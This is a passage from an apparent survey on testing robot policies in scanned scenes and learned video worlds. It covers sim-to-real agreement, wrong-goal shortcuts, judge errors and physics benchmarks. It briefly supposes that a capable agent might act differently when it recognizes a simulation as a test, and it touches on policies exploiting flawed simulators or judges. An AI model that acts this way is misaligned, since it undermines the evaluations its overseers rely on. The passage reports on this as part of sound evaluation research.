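Nishizawa and colleagues then deliberately damaged the splat backgrounds. They cut holes in the ceiling, added floating blobs above the table, or warped the table's surface, and left the physics unchanged. Holes and blobs each reduced the agreement from 8 to 7 of the 9 comparisons. The lost comparison had been nearly tied, with 15 successes against 14 in 80 simulated trials. But one hole changed the counts to 1 against 9, so a fault well away from the task can affect what the policies do.

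Image quality was a poor guide to which scenes to trust. Of five methods that used quality scores to predict whether a scene would rank two policies correctly, the best was right in 32 of 45 cases. Assuming that every scene ranked the policies correctly would have been right in 35.

Most of this work uses rigid objects. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation* (2025) extends it to soft ones, with tasks such as packing a plush toy and routing a rope, and also reports a strong correlation with real trials.

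Companies have begun to offer such evaluations as a product. The most ambitious account comes from World Labs, which described its own real-to-sim-to-real system in a July 2026 article. In the main test, one robot arm passes a cube to another. The company ran each saved version of a policy 2,000 times in simulation and 100 times in reality, half of them with the cube in positions outside the training area. It reports that the policies ranked in the same order in simulation as in reality, that the simulated results tracked their progress during training, and that failures occurred in similar parts of the table. The article's text gives no correlation coefficient, and the detailed comparison covers only this task.

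### Whether policies fail for the same reason

Success rates don't distinguish between kinds of failure, even when a simulated copy of a scene predicts them perfectly. For example, two robots might each fetch the mug in 60% of attempts, both in a real kitchen and in its copy. If the first drops the mug in the remaining attempts and the second brings a glass instead, only the second has a problem with its goal, but their success rates are the same.

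In many kitchens, even the detailed record of the trials would not be enough to identify the robot's goal. If the mug is by the sink in the real kitchen, it is by the sink in an exact copy too, so the possible goals can't be told apart in either scene. High agreement between simulation and reality is then evidence that the copy is accurate, but not evidence about the robot's goal.

Simulated and real success rates can also agree while the types of failure differ. In this invented example, testing in the copy would miss most of the wrong-object errors.

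| Outcome in 100 attempts | Real kitchen | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Brings the mug | 60 | 60 |
| Brings the glass | 30 | 5 |
| Drops the mug | 10 | 35 |

Nishizawa and colleagues' simulator has a known distortion of this kind, though in the opposite direction. An object sticks to the gripper as soon as both fingers touch it. This prevents the slow, artificial slipping that the physics engine produces, but it also removes real failures in which the object slips out. The simulator may therefore rank two policies correctly and still misrepresent how they fail.

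Some evaluations compare more than the final score. Li and colleagues found that SIMPLER could predict how policies would respond to changes such as a different texture on the robot's arm. World Labs shows a policy grasping dangerously close to the edge of a cube in both simulation and reality. Ranawaka and colleagues scored each step of a task separately, which raised the average correlation from 0.90 to 0.95 and showed which step needed more training data.

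The broadest comparison of this kind, *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), pairs nine tabletop tasks on a real arm with close but not exact counterparts in existing simulators. It tests five VLAs under changes to the image (such as lighting or blur), the layout, the wording of the instruction, and the object to be handled. It covers 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real trials.

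To compare the effects, they gave each change a sensitivity score. If $Q_d$ is a policy's success rate under change $d$, the score is

$$I_d=\frac{Q_{\max}-Q_d}{Q_{\max}-Q_{\min}}$$

where $Q_{\max}$ and $Q_{\min}$ are the policy's rates under the least and most damaging changes. The least damaging change therefore scores 0 and the most damaging scores 1. The table gives the averages over the five policies for reality and two of the simulators.

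| Where | Image | Layout | Wording | New object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real arm | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

Trials in REALM, a simulator with realistic images and a carefully matched controller, produced the same order as real trials. A developer using VLA-Arena would have concluded that layout was the main weakness and new objects a minor one.

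SIMPLER was also tested, but not with new objects. Its scores are based on a different set of changes, so comparing them directly with the others would be misleading.

The scores also don't measure how many percentage points each change takes off a policy's success rate. A policy with success rates of 60%, 50%, 30% and 20% gets scores of 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1. A policy with rates of 60%, 59%, 57% and 56% gets the same scores, although its success rate barely drops. Each average real success rate is also based on only about 45 trials per policy and type of change, five for each task.

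Agreement on the ranking of policies also varied with the type of change. It was measured by Spearman correlation, the Pearson correlation of the ranks instead of the scores. For VLA-Arena, the correlation was 1 under reworded instructions and 0 under image changes, so a simulator that ranks policies accurately under one type of change may be useless for another. The average correlations were 0.70 for REALM, 0.58 for VLA-Arena and 0.40 for SIMPLER.

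As in PolaRiS, a little training in the simulator improved agreement with the real trials. After the researchers tuned the policies on a few REALM demonstrations, the average Spearman correlation rose to 0.88, and the sensitivity scores came closer to the real ones. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the sensitivity scores matched reality less well than with no tuning, although the ranking remained reasonable. The researchers suggest that the policies had overfitted to each task and reacted less to changes such as new wording. A tester looking for wrong goals would want to avoid this, because a robot that has learned to ignore the instruction in the simulator may still follow it in reality.

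Even an accurate sensitivity score doesn't show whether an agent failed because it pursued the wrong goal or because it lost a skill. Choi and colleagues recorded these faults separately in their 240 real trials, but not in simulation.

None of these evaluations reports shortcut rates for the same crossed test in both a captured scene and the original place. This comparison would need fairly few real trials. Suppose a robot in the copy follows the sink instead of the instruction in half of its crossed trials. If the tester runs 20 crossed trials in the real kitchen and sees no shortcuts, the real shortcut rate is probably below 14%, so the rate measured in the copy was too high. If about ten of the 20 trials show shortcuts, the tester can search for more such failures in the copy with some confidence that they also occur in the real kitchen.

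### When the simulated look becomes a cue

Many developers train robots on simulated and real demonstrations together. The two kinds of images look different, so a robot could use the difference as a spurious cue. If every simulated demonstration involved a mug and every real one a glass, the robot could learn to fetch the mug when a kitchen looks simulated and the glass when it looks real. It might then bring the glass when asked for the mug in a real kitchen.

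Robot policies can represent simulated and real scenes differently even when the representations look well matched in a simplified plot. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (2026), a small classifier used a policy's internal representation of a scene to identify whether it was simulated or real, with about 100% accuracy.

A policy can benefit from being able to tell simulation from reality. *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* (2025) studied robots that push an object across a surface, and for one experiment it used a second simulator in place of reality. The policy learned from 2,000 demonstrations in the first simulator and only 50 in the second. When tested in the second, it moved much more like those 50 demonstrations than like the 2,000. Removing the visual difference between the simulators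 lowered its success rate, because the physics differed and each simulator called for different movements. The 2026 analysis similarly found that, on one task, policies did worse when two environments differed only in their physics than when they also looked different.

A policy can reasonably use whether an image looks simulated or real to set how hard it pushes, but not to choose what it fetches. Developers can keep the cue available for force and discourage its use for choosing tasks by including the same tasks, in the same proportions, in the simulated and real data, so that the look carries no information about the task. Ranawaka and colleagues used simulated and real data that covered the same task, and co-training on both raised one policy's real-world success rate at storing a marker from 60% to 92%.

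The small simulated datasets that developers use to prepare policies for testing are more of a concern. They cover far fewer tasks than the original real data, so a policy could learn to associate a simulated look with those few tasks. Jain and colleagues found slightly better agreement after co-training on other tasks in the test scenes than after co-training on the test tasks themselves. They suspect that co-training on the test tasks led to quick overfitting. The result is consistent with policies learning such an association, but they did not test for it.

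The two co-training studies show that a policy's behaviour can depend on whether the scene looks simulated, so a low shortcut rate in simulation doesn't guarantee a low one in reality. A capable agent might also behave differently because it recognizes the simulation as a test. The studies aren't evidence of this, since their policies were adjusting their movements to different physics, which doesn't require understanding that one of the environments is a test.

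### Varying a copy of one place

A captured scene can reproduce one place faithfully, but only as it was arranged on the day of the scan. It has to be edited to show what happens when the mug and the sink are apart. Running more trials in the same scene doesn't add new arrangements. Nishizawa and colleagues ran 80 simulated trials per policy, but all of them began with the objects in the same nominal positions and differed mainly in the random numbers the policy used to choose its movements.

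In *Phone2Proc*, Deitke, Hendrix and colleagues (2022) trained agents to find objects in real buildings. One agent practised in a single exact replica of an apartment that had taken five days to model by hand. It succeeded every time in the replica and in 11 of 15 trials in the real apartment.

When the researchers then moved an object in the apartment by just 1.5 metres, the agent failed because it had memorized where everything was. After they pushed the dining furniture closer to the wall, the agent was looking for the television and declared that it had found it when it saw a lamp, which stood next to the television in the replica.

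The researchers' own method gave up some accuracy for variety. A person scanned the place with a phone, which recorded the walls and large objects such as sofas, sinks and televisions. A program then generated 1,000 versions, keeping the walls and large objects roughly where they were and varying the small objects, materials, lighting and clutter. The scan didn't record the lamp, so the versions didn't copy its position beside the television.

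An agent trained on these versions also succeeded in 11 of 15 trials in the unchanged apartment, and it coped with every change the researchers tried. They apparently tested most changes only once per agent, so those trials illustrate the difference between agents but are too few to measure it. Stronger evidence for the method as a whole comes from 75 trials per method across five real places. Agents trained on variants of the place succeeded in 70.7% of trials, compared with 34.7% for an agent trained only on other generated houses.

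Current systems can also edit the small objects. Ranawaka and colleagues turn one captured scene into many "cousins", which have different objects, layouts or tasks but still allow the same kinds of action. Training with varied objects raised the real-world success rate by 50 percentage points when the task was to put an unfamiliar pot on a stove. In new layouts of the marker task, a policy trained with varied layouts succeeded in 16% of attempts, while one trained only on the exact copy of the scene never succeeded.

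These edits can include distinguishing scenes if someone asks for them. A tester could move the mug to the windowsill of a captured kitchen and put a glass by the sink, leaving the rest of the room unchanged. But the measured agreement with reality applies only to the kitchen as scanned. Moving the mug may expose a part of the counter that the camera never saw, or require a reach that the simulated arm performs differently from the real one. The tester would need to test a few of the same changes in the real kitchen before relying on thousands of edited copies.

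## Learned video worlds as test grounds

Moving a mug in a 3D capture of a kitchen requires a 3D model of the mug, a collision shape, and a patch for any part of the counter missing from the footage. A learned video world requires only a picture of the new arrangement, because a neural network generates the video that follows. This makes unusual scenes easy to produce, but it is hard to know whether the robot would do the same thing in a real kitchen.

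### How a video model replaces the simulator

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Ctrl-World*, connect a video model to a robot policy in a loop:

1. A tester provides a starting picture from each of the robot's cameras and a written instruction.
2. The policy receives both and outputs about one second of movement.
3. A program works out where the robot's hand would be at each moment of that second, and the video model predicts what every camera would show.
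4. The policy receives the last predicted pictures and chooses its next movements. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the attempt ends.
5. A person watches the video and judges whether the robot succeeded.

Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) formalize this kind of test in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, but use a vision-language model as the judge. Slightly simplified, the estimated success rate of a policy $\pi$ with instruction $g$ is

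$$\hat\rho(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[\hat R(o_0,\dots,o_H;g)\big],\qquad a_t\sim\pi(o_t,g),\qquad o_{t+1}\sim\hat T(o_0,\dots,o_t,a_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the picture at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the action. The video model $\hat T$ replaces the physics, and the judge $\hat R$ replaces the program that reads the mug's coordinates. The model may generate something that would not happen, and the judge may give the wrong verdict on a correct video.

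Unlike a physics engine, which keeps track of objects that no camera can see, a video model has only its earlier pictures, so a mug may move or vanish while the robot looks away. To prevent this, Ctrl-World receives pictures from seven earlier moments, one to two seconds apart, each labelled with the arm's position. When the arm returns to a position, the model can draw on what the cameras showed there before. Its videos stay consistent for more than 20 seconds, which is long enough to put a glove in a box but not to search a house. In Quevedo and colleagues' tests, predictions improved with up to nine frames of memory but got worse with 19.

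Ctrl-World also predicts the views of all three cameras together. Models with a single view sometimes showed an object snapping into the gripper before the gripper had touched it. The training data came from 95,599 recorded attempts in 564 scenes, and about 19,000 of those attempts failed. Guo and colleagues consider the failures crucial, since a model trained only on successes has little basis for predicting failure.

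### Agents in worlds made from a sentence

Genie 3, which Google first showed in August 2025, generates a world from a description or a picture, and a player moves through it in real time with a keyboard and mouse. Google opened it to subscribers in the United States in January 2026 (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*). In October, it announced Genie 4, which adds sound, more advanced physics and steering by Google's Gemini models (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026, *Genie 4*). The version released to subscribers in November also lets users edit a world (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). According to *Like 2021 with LLMs*, heise online's interview with two of Genie's makers, the team is thinking mostly of robotics and simulating disasters rather than games.

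Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 (SIMA Team, 2025) is the best-known agent to enter Genie 3's worlds. It is a Gemini model trained further on seven commercial games and three research environments. It sees only the screen and acts only through the keyboard and mouse, so it can enter any world a person can play. In its training environments, it succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and nearly as often as people. In Minecraft, which was not among its training games, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories.

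The tests in Genie 3 were much less formal. The researchers generated photorealistic natural and urban scenes and told the agent to go to particular places. They report that the agent did well, especially at navigation, but give no success rate. These tests show that an agent trained in games can act in a generated world, but not whether it would still go to the right place if a familiar cue pointed to the wrong one.

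SIMA 2 can also practise without human demonstrations. One Gemini model proposes a task that looks achievable, SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model scores the video from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as a success. The agent then trains on the scored attempts. The team used this method in worlds from Genie 3 and in ASKA, a Viking survival game new to the agent. Its scores on a fixed set of ASKA tasks rose from round to round until they passed 50 across the whole set.

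This method needs no access to the world's internal state, so it suits video worlds. But the agent, the task setter and the judge are all Gemini models, so they may share mistakes. If all three mistook a sugar bowl for a mug, the agent would get a high score for fetching the sugar bowl. The scoring rules deduct marks for unnecessary actions, which would help to expose a wrong goal. A robot that brought the glass before the mug would lose marks even though it completed the task.

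### Comparing video trials with real ones

Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind made the most thorough comparison with reality in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. They adapted Veo 2, a text-to-video model, to predict four camera views of a two-armed robot from its planned movements. They tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks, such as putting grapes in a box. The whole study includes more than 1,600 real trials.

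In ordinary conditions, each policy attempted 80 combinations of scene and instruction, both in the video model and on the real robot. People scored every eight-second attempt. The video model ranked the policies accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones but were lower.

The researchers then used an image generator to edit the overhead camera's picture according to a written request, and a second version of Veo to generate the other three views. The edits added a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle instead of the usual one. The researchers also rebuilt these scenes on a real table as closely as they could.

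For the strongest policy, the video model predicted that the toys would affect performance least, the cloth more, and the unfamiliar object most. The real trials produced nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06. Both figures come from one policy under a handful of conditions, so they are uncertain. The researchers also compared five policies under each type of change. The predictions agreed well with the real results for the cloths and toys. With unfamiliar objects, every policy did badly, so there was little difference between them to predict.

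Quevedo and colleagues developed their system into *WorldGym*, which needs only one starting picture. They tested three robot policies in it, again with a vision-language model as the judge. According to a published summary, the results in *WorldGym* had a correlation of 0.78 with real success rates.

Guo and colleagues compared three policies in Ctrl-World and on a real arm, with tasks such as folding a towel and closing a laptop. They measured separately whether the robot followed the instruction and whether it completed the task. The video model predicted instruction following well but underestimated task completion. It handled collisions, sliding and rotation poorly, and sometimes failed to show the robot trying again after a missed grasp.

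This pattern is useful for finding wrong goals. A shortcut rate depends on which object the robot reaches for, and this is visible before the gripper touches anything, which is when the physics gets harder. A video model could therefore be accurate enough to show that a robot is reaching for the glass, even if it can't predict whether the glass will slip.

Ctrl-World could also help correct such errors. The VLA π0.5 tended to grasp the same object on every attempt at a task, so the researchers reworded the instructions or changed the arm's starting position to get more varied behaviour. They generated 400 attempts per task, kept the 25 to 50 that people judged successful, and trained π0.5 on them. Its success rate on tasks with unfamiliar objects and instructions rose from 38.7% to 83.4%.

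### Requesting the awkward scene

A tester with an image generator and a video model can use one sentence to request a mug on the windowsill and a glass by the sink, even if no rule or editing tool provides for that arrangement.

One of Choromanski and colleagues' edits may already have exposed a wrong goal. Their robot normally put a banana in a bowl. The researchers added a pink brush to the picture and told the robot to put the brush in the bowl, but in the generated video it reached for the banana. They found that in a significant share of the failures with unfamiliar objects, the robot likewise turned to something more familiar.

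The cause is unclear from the video. The policy may have been trained so often on bananas that it ignored the instruction, or it may not have recognized the brush. A second test without the banana could help separate these explanations. If the robot then picked up the brush when told to, but left it alone when told to pick up something else, it evidently could recognize the brush.

The same study used edited pictures to search for dangerous behaviour. The researchers generated pairs of pictures and requests, and a language model kept a pair only if it met three conditions:

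- The scene contained a hazard, such as a knife or a full glass.
- Neither the picture nor the request was enough by itself to show what would be safe.
- The situation was ambiguous, for example because the request mentioned "the bottle" and one of several bottles was unsafe to handle.

In one video, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly and touched a person's hand on the way. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. When the researchers set up both scenes with real props, the robot behaved as predicted, but the study doesn't report what share of the dangerous behaviour in the videos also occurred in reality.

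A similar filter could help test for wrong goals by keeping only scenes in which the instruction and a suspected proxy lead to different objects. This would do the opposite of the plausibility checks that remove odd scenes from generated homes.

Driving companies especially need unusual scenes, because many of the most dangerous ones are too rare to record in large numbers. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a simulator built on Genie 3 that produces both camera images and lidar, the distance measurements Waymo's cars make with lasers. The company has used it to generate a tornado, a flooded street with floating furniture, a broken-down truck facing the wrong way, and an elephant.

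Engineers can control a scene in three ways. They can write a sentence to set the weather or time of day, or to describe a new scene. They can use a layout to set the roads, the traffic lights and what other road users do. They can also use driving commands to send the car along a different route from the recorded one, for example to test whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way. Waymo notes that Gaussian splats made from a recorded drive break down when the new route strays too far from the original, while the learned model still produces realistic views. But those views contain invented details wherever the recording had none.

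Testers could use layout control to run a crossed test. A driving system might learn to move off when the car in front does, because that car usually moves when the light turns green. The agent that followed its partner to the coloured spheres made much the same mistake. To check for it, a tester could make the car in front drive through a red light and see whether the system follows. Waymo's account doesn't mention such a test or give figures for how closely the system's behaviour in generated scenes matches its behaviour on the road.

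### Successes that would not happen

Tests for wrong goals need unusual scenes, which are the ones a video model has learned least about. Quevedo and colleagues measured how much unfamiliar behaviour can skew results from the first version of their system. They used the LIBERO simulator in place of the real world, so they knew the true success rates. They tested OpenVLA, whose behaviour was part of the video model's training data, and then three copies with increasing amounts of random noise.

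| Policy | Tasks | True success | Success in the video model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | LIBERO-Spatial | 91% | 69% |
| OpenVLA | LIBERO-Object | 72% | 56% |
| OpenVLA | LIBERO-Goal | 56% | 28% |
| OpenVLA | LIBERO-Long | 47% | 16% |
| With little noise | All | 9% | 50% |
| With more noise | All | 6% | 28% |
| With most noise | All | 0% | 12% |

The video model underestimated the familiar policy and greatly overestimated the unfamiliar ones. The researchers point out that it still ranked the three noisy copies correctly. But the ranking is wrong once the familiar policy is included. That policy's four results average 67% in the simulator but only 42% in the video model, below the least noisy copy's 50%. With standard errors of around 15 points, the video model's ordering of these two policies could be due to chance, but the familiar policy's true lead of more than 55 points does not appear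 in its results.

The 2026 survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* also warns, in general terms, that a simulator adjusted to familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits an error in the model. Good agreement for eight versions of one policy is therefore weak evidence of how well the simulator would evaluate a different kind of policy.

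One likely cause is that the video model's predictions depend too little on the robot's movements. *Scaling Real-World Robot Policy Evaluation via Discrete Diffusion World Model* argues that current designs struggle to capture the effects of actions, even with extra recordings of failures. If a mug in the training videos was nearly always lifted once a gripper came near it, the model can predict most videos well even if it ignores whether the fingers closed in the right place. The simulator is then relying on a shortcut, similar to those that testers look for in robots.

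The two shortcuts could even be the same. Quevedo and colleagues trained their video model on Open X-Embodiment. Xing and colleagues' three policies had learned from the same collection to reach for a can of cola instead of a spoon, and the video model may have learned some of the same associations. The video model's mistakes also include changing one object into another and making an orange disappear. If it turned the glass by the sink into a mug as the robot lifted it, a robot with the wrong goal would appear to succeed.

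The danger may be smaller in this kind of test than with the noisy copies, because a robot that confidently picks up the glass still moves much as it did in training. A tester can also measure the problem by running a policy that can't do the task, since any successes must then be false, like the 12% in the table's last row. For a crossed test, recording which object the gripper approaches first would be safer than relying on the final picture.

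Training video models on more action data seems to help. *World-in-World* (Zhang et al., 2026) found that better-looking video doesn't guarantee success at tasks, and that responding correctly to actions matters more. Further training on recorded actions also improved results more than switching to a better video generator. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) compared seven video models in over 324,000 test runs. The model built from its findings, with more than 12,000 hours of training data, beat strong competitors by 14.9% on the study's main measure of agreement.

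### Changing only one thing

Changing one detail in a text prompt can also change parts of the generated world that the prompt doesn't mention. If a tester asks for two kitchens, one with the mug by the sink and one with it on the windowsill, the generator may also change the mug's size, the light or the distance to the counter.

Editing a photograph keeps more of the scene fixed, but in Choromanski and colleagues' method, both the edit and the reconstruction of the other three views can still introduce unintended changes. A tester could check for this by running the original photograph through both steps with a request for an unimportant change, such as moving a spoon in a far corner. If the robot's behaviour still changed, the mug's position would not be the cause. Generating several versions of each edit would also help, since accidental changes should differ between versions.

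Wang, Chou and colleagues' *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation* describes the 3D World Simulator, which predicts a 3D scene instead of flat pictures. Several cameras supply a cloud of coloured points, which a network compresses into a coarse 3D grid. A second network predicts the next grid from earlier ones and the robot's action. The system then turns the predicted grid back into fine particles, each a Gaussian splat, and renders them from any viewpoint. It runs at more than 50 frames per second on a single graphics card.

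As in other 3D worlds, an object's position is consistent across all views. The researchers can also train a version that keeps the room separate from the area where the robot works, and they have placed one recorded task in four different scanned rooms. A tester could swap the rooms without altering the objects on the table, which would suit a crossed test that includes backgrounds.

Moving a single object would be harder. The system deliberately doesn't track individual particles from one moment to the next, because this is difficult with cloth or with objects hidden in a hand. It therefore has positions but no entry labelled "mug" that a tester could edit or a program could check. The project page shows policies succeeding and failing inside the model at tasks such as folding cloth and inserting a plug, and real robots running policies trained only on the model's data. The page gives no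 figures for how closely results in the model match real trials, and warns that cloth looks strange if a user moves the arms to places the training data doesn't cover.

### What the judge can miss

Even when a video world predicts an outcome correctly, the score is wrong if the judge mislabels the video. Quevedo and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a judge on videos with known outcomes. It recognized 95% of the successes in simulated LIBERO-Object videos and 81% in real-robot videos, and it seldom mistook a failure for a success.

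Successes that the judge misses can make a policy look worse than it is, but they don't explain most of the underestimates in the table. On LIBERO-Object, a judge that missed 5% of successes would lower the rate from the true 72% to about 68%, but the measured rate was 56%. Unless the judge did much worse with generated videos than with ordinary ones, most of the gap came from the video model.

Asking the judge several times reduces random errors. *World-Gymnast* (2026), which describes policies trained inside WorldGym, takes the majority of five verdicts on each attempt. If each verdict had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time. But five verdicts from one model on the same video are not independent. If the model can't distinguish the mug from the sugar bowl, it may be wrong all five times, and a policy in training would receive a reward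 for the wrong object.

The judge may also see only a few frames of the attempt. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) repeats WorldGym's test with three policies, 17 tasks and five video models, using Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. The judge receives only the first, middle and last frames, as in WorldGym's published code. A robot told to take the mug could therefore be judged fully successful even if it first picked up the glass and put it back.

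Even a stronger judge can't tell what happened between those pictures. To detect a wrong goal, it would need to see many more pictures and be asked which object the robot went for first, as well as whether it finished the task. The tester should then compare the judge's answers with people's answers on a sample of crossed trials, because a judge that expects mugs to be by the sink could make the same mistake as the robot.

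## Physical errors in realistic-looking worlds

Even a perfect judge would give the wrong verdict on a robot if the world around it misbehaved. The glass by the sink might vanish as the robot reached for it, or the mug on the windowsill might be impossible to grip. Such errors are easy to overlook when the pictures look real. There are four main kinds:

- Wrong motion: objects vanish, pass through each other or start moving without a cause.
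- Wrong contact: friction, grip or soft materials behave incorrectly, so a mug slips out of a firm grasp or sticks to a finger.
- Wrong collision geometry: the picture shows a mug with an open handle, but the physics engine uses a solid lump.
- Wrong material properties: the mug looks like stoneware but weighs as much as a paper cup.

A learned video world stores no collision shapes or masses, so all four errors show up as wrong motion. In a world with a physics engine, objects seldom vanish, and the other three errors matter more.

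### How accurately video models predict motion

Physics-IQ is a standard test of motion in video models. To build it, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (*Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, 2025) filmed 66 small experiments, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, from three angles. A video model receives the first three seconds of a film, or only the last frame of those seconds, and predicts the next five seconds. A program then compares the prediction with the real film on where, when and how much things moved, and on how closely the frames match. Real dominoes fall slightly differently each time, so the researchers filmed every experiment twice. A score of 100 means a prediction resembles the film as closely as the second take does.

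The best of the eight models scored 29.5. In one prediction, a burning match touched water in a glass, and a candle appeared and caught fire. Another model turned a red pool table green as soon as it started predicting, probably because most pool tables are green. This kind of error could ruin a crossed test, because the model may restore the background that usually goes with the task.

Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, audited the test. About a third of the written descriptions were unclear or wrong, and about 30% of the films contained movement that had nothing to do with the experiment. Their corrected version scores each film $n$ separately:

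$$s_n=\frac14\left[\min\left(1,\frac{r_n^{\text{MSE}}}{v_n^{\text{MSE}}}\right)+\sum_{M}\min\left(1,\frac{v_n^{M}}{r_n^{M}}\right)\right]$$

Here $M$ runs over three measures of overlap between the predicted and real movement, $v$ is the value for the prediction, and $r$ is the value for the second real take. MSE is the average squared difference between pixels, and its ratio is inverted because lower is better. The corrections changed the order of six models considerably, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of only 0.46 between the old and new rankings.

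*K2V* (O'Mahony, Olmeda Reino and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest scores, which are for models that start from one picture and a description.

| Model | Physics-IQ Verified score |
|---|---|
| K2V with Wan2.2-14B | 55.0 |
| FLUX 3 (large) | 51.1 |
| Odyssey 3 Pro | 50.0 |
| Cosmos3-Super | 42.7 |
| Wan2.2-14B alone | 32.2 |
| Sora 2 | 26.5 |

Models that start from a few seconds of video have improved too. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026) reports a score of 62.0 on the original scale, about twice the best score of a year earlier.

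K2V gets its score by having a language model plan how the scene will develop, an image editor draw the key moments, and the video model Wan2.2 fill in the rest. Giving a smaller version of Wan2.2 six evenly spaced frames from the real video raised its score from 27.7 to 67.4, so much of the difficulty lies in working out what will happen rather than in drawing it. K2V still makes physical errors. One of its plans had an unbalanced stack of blocks stay standing, and balls sometimes rolled along curved paths between the key frames. In its present form, K2V also can't serve as a world for an agent, because it fixes five seconds of events in advance and the agent's actions can't change them. Generating those five seconds also takes about half an hour.

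### Whether better pictures mean better physics

Motamed and colleagues also tested whether models that make more realistic-looking videos are better at physics. They showed a language model pairs of real and generated videos and asked which one was generated. It picked out Sora's videos only 55.6% of the time, close to guessing. Yet Sora had the lowest physics score (10.0), partly because it often cut to a new camera angle, which the physics test penalizes. Across all eight models, realism and physics scores were not significantly correlated (r = −0.46, p = 0.249). But with so few models, only a correlation stronger than about 0.71 would have been significant, so the study can't rule out a moderate link. O'Mahony and colleagues credit the finding to Physics-IQ Verified, an audit that only restates it.

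*PVBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, scores different kinds of physical error separately. It uses specialized vision models to estimate the sizes, positions and speeds of objects in generated videos, then checks these estimates against physical laws. The table gives the results for models that start from a picture. "Mechanics" covers stability, forces, momentum and energy.

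| Model | Picture quality | Geometry | Materials | Motion | Mechanics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 67.7 | 50.3 | 43.4 | 54.4 | 29.0 |
| Wan2.2 | 66.6 | 45.8 | 31.1 | 52.6 | 23.6 |
| MiniMax H3 | 62.5 | 48.9 | 34.2 | 50.7 | 20.1 |
| Wan2.1 | 59.2 | 40.9 | 28.0 | 53.9 | 24.0 |
| LingBot-Video | 58.1 | 50.8 | 33.4 | 60.7 | 26.8 |
| SANA-Video 2.0 | 48.4 | 35.8 | 21.3 | 48.0 | 19.5 |

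Chen and colleagues conclude that visual quality does not guarantee physical plausibility. In their results, picture quality has a correlation of 0.73 with the average of the four physical scores, but this falls to 0.23 when one model, SANA-Video, is excluded. Picture quality may therefore help to identify a very weak model, but it is a poor guide to which of the better models to trust.

In 10 of 12 comparisons, physical scores were lower for scenes with robots, clutter, hidden objects or a moving camera. The comparisons covered six models, each tested with and without a starting picture.

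The benchmark also casts doubt on the judges that many video worlds use. When a language model scored the physics directly, it gave full marks 73.7% of the time, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.14 with people's ratings, compared with 0.84 for the measured quantities. Such a judge may reliably recognize whether the mug has reached the table but miss that it passed through the tap on the way.

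### Shapes, weights and friction that the picture doesn't show

Collision shapes can be very accurate under good conditions. *Splatting Physical Scenes* (2025) describes reconstructing household objects from 50 simulated images each, with known camera positions. Even without surface smoothing, the error was 0.237 mm². This corresponds to a typical distance of half a millimetre or less, which is unlikely to matter when a robot lifts a mug.

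Scans of real scenes are less dependable, and the usual image-quality scores may not reveal errors in their geometry. *A Comparative Evaluation of Geometric Accuracy in NeRF and Gaussian Splatting* (Zieliński, Vykysalý et al., 2026) therefore introduces a separate test of surface accuracy with 19 scenes. Even small gaps in a scan can make simulation a much worse predictor of real performance. In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong et al., 2019), deleting 5% of the triangles from the scan of a room reduced the correlation between simulated and real navigation results by 23%.

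Gaussian splats also make collisions hard to detect, because software has to decide when a robot touches a cloud of soft blobs. *ReMoSPLAT* (2025) describes a test that imitated a bad scan by adding 1,000 stray points to the 50,000 used to start the reconstruction. One method treated every blob as solid, even the nearly transparent ones, and detected collisions in empty air. Another calculated depth from several virtual cameras, which filtered out the faint blobs. *CollisionSplatting* (2026) attributes one method's lower performance to the assumption that the blobs are round.

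The opposite error comes from simplifying a shape too much. If a simulator wraps a mug in a single convex shape, that shape covers the mouth and fills the hole in the handle, so a robot can't put a spoon in the mug. Using several convex pieces for each object, as EmbodiedGen V2 does, reduces this problem.

Mass and friction are harder still, because a picture doesn't show them. Ye and colleagues list the shortage of physical data about objects among the field's main bottlenecks. Some systems fall back on a default density or a language model's estimate. The consequences are easy to calculate for a gripper that holds an object of mass $m$ between two fingers. With a friction coefficient $\mu$ and gravity $g$, each finger has to press with a force of at least

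$$F=\frac{mg}{2\mu}$$

A mug made from 100 cm³ of plastic weighs about 100 g, and the same mug in stoneware weighs about 240 g. If the coefficient of friction $\mu$ is 0.5, a gripper must press on each side with about 1 newton to hold the plastic mug and about 2.4 newtons to hold the stoneware one. A robot that learned in simulation to press with 1.5 newtons would lift the plastic mug but drop the stoneware one, even if the two looked identical.

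### How agents exploit a faulty world

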